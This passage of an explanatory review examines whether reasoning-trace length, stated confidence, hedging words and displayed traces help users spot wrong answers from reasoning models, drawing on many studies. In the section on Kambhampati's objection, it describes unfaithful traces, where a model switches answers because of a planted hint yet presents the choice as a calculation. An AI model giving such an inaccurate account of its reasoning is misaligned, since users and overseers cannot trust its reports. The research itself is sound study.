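The later estimate was better in five of the six cases, but only Claude's improvement in mathematics was clearly larger than the margin of error. Claude's estimates before solving the mathematics questions didn't distinguish those it would get right from those it would get wrong. So users can't reliably replace their own judgment by asking a model in advance whether a question is too hard for it, though GPT-5.4's estimates in mathematics had some value.

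### Long traces and wrong answers

Wrong answers tend to come with longer traces. *U-Space* (2026) reports that on four tests the median trace for a wrong answer was between 1.33 and 4.79 times as long as the median for a right one. But the lengths overlapped too much to tell from length alone whether a given answer was wrong.

*Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well trace length separates right answers from wrong ones. For one model, OpenThinker2-32B, the AUROC averaged 0.73 over ten tests, ranging from 0.62 on graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia. Length was about as good a signal as the confidence the models stated when asked, and adding the two together nearly always worked better than using either alone.

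To see what 0.73 means in practice, suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong and a user checks the 20% of answers with the longest traces. If the lengths of right and wrong traces follow bell curves of equal width on some scale, the user will find a little under half of the errors, and about 7% of the unchecked answers will still be wrong. That is better than checking a random 20%, but a short trace alone is not enough reason to rely on an answer.

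A reasoning trace may be long because the question needs a lot of work or because the model followed unhelpful lines of reasoning. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found evidence of both. Harder questions took longer reasoning, but among attempts at the same question, the shorter ones did better.

Suppose correct attempts at an easy question average 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 3,000, while correct attempts at a hard question average 8,000 and wrong ones 12,000. A 3,000-token trace then suggests a wrong answer if the question is easy but a correct one if it is hard. A user who sees a single trace has to judge how hard the question is in order to interpret the trace's length, so the trace can't replace that judgment.

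The length of a reasoning trace seems to help predict errors even after accounting for a judgment of the question's difficulty. Devic and colleagues studied 10,000 mathematics questions that GPT-4o had graded for difficulty, and found that length predicted errors better than chance within each grade. A long trace on a question that looks easy might therefore be a useful warning of an error. But the grades came from a model, and models are poor judges of what people find hard. There would also be false alarms. QwQ, for example, wrote 901 tokens on 2 + 3 and got it right.

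Part of the link between length and error could be a side effect of training. A common form of the reinforcement learning used to train these models divides each attempt's influence by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per word than a short one. Devic and colleagues trained a small model with and without this feature. Length became a somewhat better signal of error in both cases, so the feature can't be the whole explanation.

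Some researchers have concluded that the length of a response becomes a useful signal of error only after a model is trained for reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, disputes this. On a set of competition mathematics problems, length predicted errors about equally well for four models that reasoned at length (an average AUROC of 0.872) and four that didn't (0.878). Althoubi thinks the format of the questions explains the disagreement. AUROC ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where some problems need far more writing than others, but only from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions.

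Lucky guesses also limit any such signal on multiple-choice tests. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model, got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right, and Althoubi estimates that more than half of those right answers were guesses. Nothing in the model's output can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so even the best possible signal would have scored only 0.735. As a predictor of errors, trace length also scored 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four tests than on the competition mathematics, depending on the model, so a user who has learned to distrust long traces on mathematics homework can't assume the habit will work as well elsewhere.

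Errors sometimes come without longer traces, or even with shorter ones. The irrelevant passages in the economics experiment caused errors without making the traces measurably longer, and on Apple's puzzles traces became shorter near the point where accuracy collapsed. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.58 on its longest traces and 0.50 on its shortest, perhaps because thoroughness helps in finding every cause and effect in a document.

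Palod and Stechly (2025), in *Performative Thinking?*, suggest a reason for such inconsistency. They trained models from scratch to solve mazes by writing out the steps of a standard search method, so they knew exactly how much work each maze required. The length of the trace matched that amount of work mainly when the maze resembled the training data, and only loosely on unfamiliar kinds of maze. They conclude that length depends more on how familiar a problem is than on how complex it is. If so, length would be a poor measure of effort, but unfamiliarity could itself be a reason to check an answer.

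### Comparing two answers to the same question

A user can ask the question again and see whether the answer changes, instead of judging one trace. The economics experiment suggested that this should work slightly better with reasoning models, because the added passage made their answers less consistent. Althoubi's larger experiment suggests the opposite. It compared each of two sizes of Qwen3 with and without extended reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when the model reasoned. For the larger model, the chance of a match rose from 10% to 19% on AIME problems and from 61% to 74% on graduate science questions.

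A repeated answer is therefore less reassuring from a reasoning model than from an ordinary one, although reasoning also makes wrong answers rarer. Agreement between attempts is still a good sign that an answer is right. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, agreement across eight attempts separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92 on the competition mathematics and 0.81 on the other tests.

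### What calibration means

Users can also ask a model for its confidence in an answer. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Out of a hundred answers given with 80% confidence, about eighty should be correct.

The expected calibration error is a common measure of the mismatch between a model's confidence and its accuracy. It groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each group. Suppose a model gives 80 answers at 95% confidence and gets 68 right (85%), a gap of 10 points. It gives another 20 at 60% confidence and gets 11 right (55%), a gap of 5 points. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9 points.

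A model's confidence helps users decide which answers to check only if it is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which AUROC measures. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model that gets 70% of its answers right and claims 70% confidence in every one is perfectly calibrated, but users can't use its confidence to choose which answers to check.

Reasoning seems to improve how well models express their confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six tests, and the reasoning model did better on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On trivia questions, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was right about as often as its counterpart (73% against 72%), but its calibration error was 4 points instead of 13. However, the paper's tables give identical results for two of the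 six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, on all sixteen figures. One set is probably a copying mistake, which would leave results for only five models.

The improvement was also much less useful on hard questions. On graduate-level questions outside mathematics, the reasoning models' stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.59, so it barely helped identify wrong answers.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models and found that they were 88% confident on average but right 79% of the time. Like people, the models were most overconfident on the hardest tests and often underconfident on easy ones. To study this more closely, the researchers gave models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, then asked them to guess the age at death and state how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of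 years of the truth. Official life tables gave the real probability.

| Required accuracy of the guess | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| Within 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

Confidence fell as the task got harder, but not nearly enough. The five reasoning models did much better than the other six. The average correlation between their confidence and the true probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others. Some of the non-reasoning models were older or smaller, which makes the comparison unfair, but DeepSeek's two models show the same difference. The calibration error was 3 points for R1, the reasoning model, and 12 for V3, the non-reasoning one.

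Newer models can still be badly overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked recent models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a rating of 90 or more, its ratings averaged about 98, but it was right only about 82% of the time. A user who trusted those ratings would expect one error in fifty answers and get nearly one in five. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of fifteen models, found that more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, but newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

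A model's stated confidence may reflect more than whether its answer is correct. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that in the models studied, including four reasoning models, it mainly reflects how firmly the model is committed to its answer. A model can be firmly committed to a mistake. Kale likewise found that confidence stayed high after models made up an answer.

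### Doubt in the trace

Many reasoning traces contain words such as "maybe" and "wait" even when nobody has asked for a confidence estimate. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 15,282 responses from fifteen small open models. The reasoning models expressed doubt three to seven times as often as ordinary ones.

For the text-only models, accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower when the response contained doubt. But when one reasoning model attempted the same mathematics problems eight times each, its doubtful attempts were right as often as the others. Doubt therefore seems to be more common on questions that are hard for the model, without indicating which attempts are wrong. A reader who already knew the question was hard for the model would learn little from the doubt.

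The number of hedging words in a trace can also mostly reflect its length, since longer traces tend to contain more of every word. Althoubi found that hedging words in the smaller Qwen3 model's traces predicted errors in mathematics well, with an AUROC of 0.807. After adjusting for length, the figure fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Wang found more hedging in failed attempts at the ARC puzzles even after a similar adjustment, but no clear difference on the relational reasoning task.

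Correcting a mistake was a better sign. In the experiment with repeated attempts, responses in which the model revised an earlier step were right 27 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same problem. This suggests that admitting an error makes a trace more trustworthy. The same study found an even stronger link between right answers and confidence that matched the strength of the reasoning. In text models, accuracy was 99.6% when GPT-4o rated the confidence as justified and 20.0% when it didn't. However, GPT-4o was given the correct answers before it made these ratings, which made it much easier to rate confidence as unjustified when the answer was wrong. This could also have inflated the figure for corrections.

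*SELFDOUBT* proposes comparing the amount of doubt in a trace with the amount of explicit checking, so that doubt counts against an answer only if the model never resolves it. This fits the results for corrections. A careful reader could do something similar without software, but would have to read the whole trace and not just notice how hesitant it sounds.

### Which steps led to the answer

A reader who wants to follow a trace needs to know which steps the model used. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can identify those steps, using traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 solved simple word problems. They removed one sentence at a time from a trace and had the model write the next part again. If a later sentence's meaning changed, they concluded that it depended on the removed sentence. Eighty people with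 university degrees then answered fifty questions, choosing each time which of four candidate sentences a later sentence depended on.

The participants answered 29% of the questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. People who spent longer on a question did no better, and neither did those with a scientific background. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right only 40% of the time. Participants did better on traces from DeepSeek-R1 (38%) than on those from Qwen3 (21%, which is below chance).

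One of the questions shows why the task was so hard. In it, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence in the trace is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice was the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model planned its next move instead of restating a fact. Most readers would presumably look for the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting that one made no difference because the model could also read the number in the original question.

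This is good evidence that people can't reconstruct how a model produced its text, but weaker evidence that traces are useless for finding mistakes. The models had solved all these problems correctly, so there were no wrong answers to detect. A reader can also check whether 3 × 60 is 180 without knowing what made the model write it.

### Kambhampati's objection to reading traces as thought

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University argue that people shouldn't treat traces as a record of thinking. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that models can reach right answers after traces that make no sense to a reader, and that whether a trace is correct is only loosely connected to whether the answer is. Familiar phrases from human problem-solving may therefore persuade people that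 the model has reasoned its way to the answer, when those phrases could have had a quite different role.

Research, including the 2025 Anthropic paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, shows that reasoning traces aren't always faithful. A faithful trace accurately reflects what led to the answer. Suppose a question includes a note suggesting option C, and the note makes the model switch from B to C. If the trace presents C as the result of a calculation and never mentions the note, it is unfaithful. A user who checks the calculation may find nothing wrong and still not learn why the model chose C.

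There is also evidence that the text affects the result. When Yoon and colleagues removed the parts of traces in which models explored alternatives and backtracked, calibration became significantly worse. Levy and colleagues could change a model's later sentences by deleting earlier ones, so the model was using its text, though not in the way readers imagined. De Varda and colleagues made a similar point about length in a reply to their critics. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science as "far from settled", even though reasoning models have solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

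A reasoning trace can help users catch errors even if it isn't a faithful record of how the model reached its answer. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how its author found it. This works when the trace contains everything the answer depends on and the reader can check it. It doesn't work for a recommendation or a judgment, because the trace may leave out an influence that makes the answer wrong.

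### What happens when people see traces

Palod and colleagues tested how traces affect people who can't check the answer themselves. High school graduates judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, with one of five kinds of supporting text, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Each group had about 25 people.

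| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The researchers conclude that traces make people more likely to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. The table supports this only for right answers. People who saw the full trace accepted 54.0% of the wrong answers, almost exactly the same share as people who saw only the answer. They also accepted more right answers, so the trace seems to have helped them a little. But each percentage is based on only about a hundred judgments, so even the 15-point rise in accepted right answers is only just larger than chance would easily produce.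 The lower acceptance of wrong answers in the last row could well be due to chance.

People accepted about half of the wrong answers whatever they were shown. If the same acceptance rates held for a model that is right 90% of the time, 9.1% of the answers people accepted would be wrong if they saw only the answer, and 7.4% if they also read the trace, so reading a long technical text would protect them very little.

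People's reactions to the trace were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. They accepted 87% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they didn't. But the published figures imply that 45% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace helpful, compared with 56% when they didn't. A trace that seems clear is therefore hardly any reason to trust the answer, though one that makes no sense to the reader is a slight reason to doubt it.

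People are much better at finding errors when the working is short and they can follow it. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 explain its answers in six formats and planted one error in some of the explanations. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for the errors. With plain step-by-step working, they found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and wrongly reported an error in 7.7% of the correct explanations. When GPT-5 first set out a plan and then followed it, they found only 57.1% of the errors and wrongly reported one in 19.2% of the correct explanations. Yet more people preferred the planned format (26%) than the plain one (22%).

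The percentages imply only about 22 planted errors per format, which is enough to show a real difference in finding errors but not in false alarms. The explanations averaged fewer than four steps, on problems that most participants could probably have solved. A native reasoning trace can run to thousands of tokens and include several abandoned attempts, so the 95.5% is weak evidence of how often someone would find the one bad step in it.

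People may stop checking even a short explanation once they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave participants flawed chains of reasoning and found that those who agreed with the model or trusted it more detected fewer of the errors. They also tended to miss omissions. Agreement is a particular problem on questions that look easy, because the user often already has an answer in mind. If the model makes the same mistake as the user, as it might on the bat-and-ball problem, the trace will seem to confirm the user's answer.

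### What the products display

Users can look for these signs only if the product shows the trace. Palod and colleagues write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries of their models' traces rather than the traces themselves. DeepSeek-R1 provides the full text, and anyone who runs an open model such as Qwen3 can read everything it writes. Some requests produce no trace.

A summary hides most of the signs discussed above. Its length depends on the software that wrote it, and it may leave out hesitations, corrections and the step that went wrong. In the experiment with exam questions, people who saw a summary judged 56.2% of the answers correctly. This fell between the results for people who saw only the answer and those who saw the full trace, but the groups were too small to establish the order. Developers who pay by the token can still see how much a model wrote before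 answering, and anyone using a chat product can notice a long wait, but neither tells them much unless they know what is usual for that model on similar questions.

Users of any of these products can still ask for arguments for and against an answer. In the same experiment, such arguments, written by a separate model after DeepSeek-R1 had answered, helped people as much as the full trace did. A user could therefore take an answer from one company's model and ask another company's model to argue both sides, without seeing either model's reasoning.
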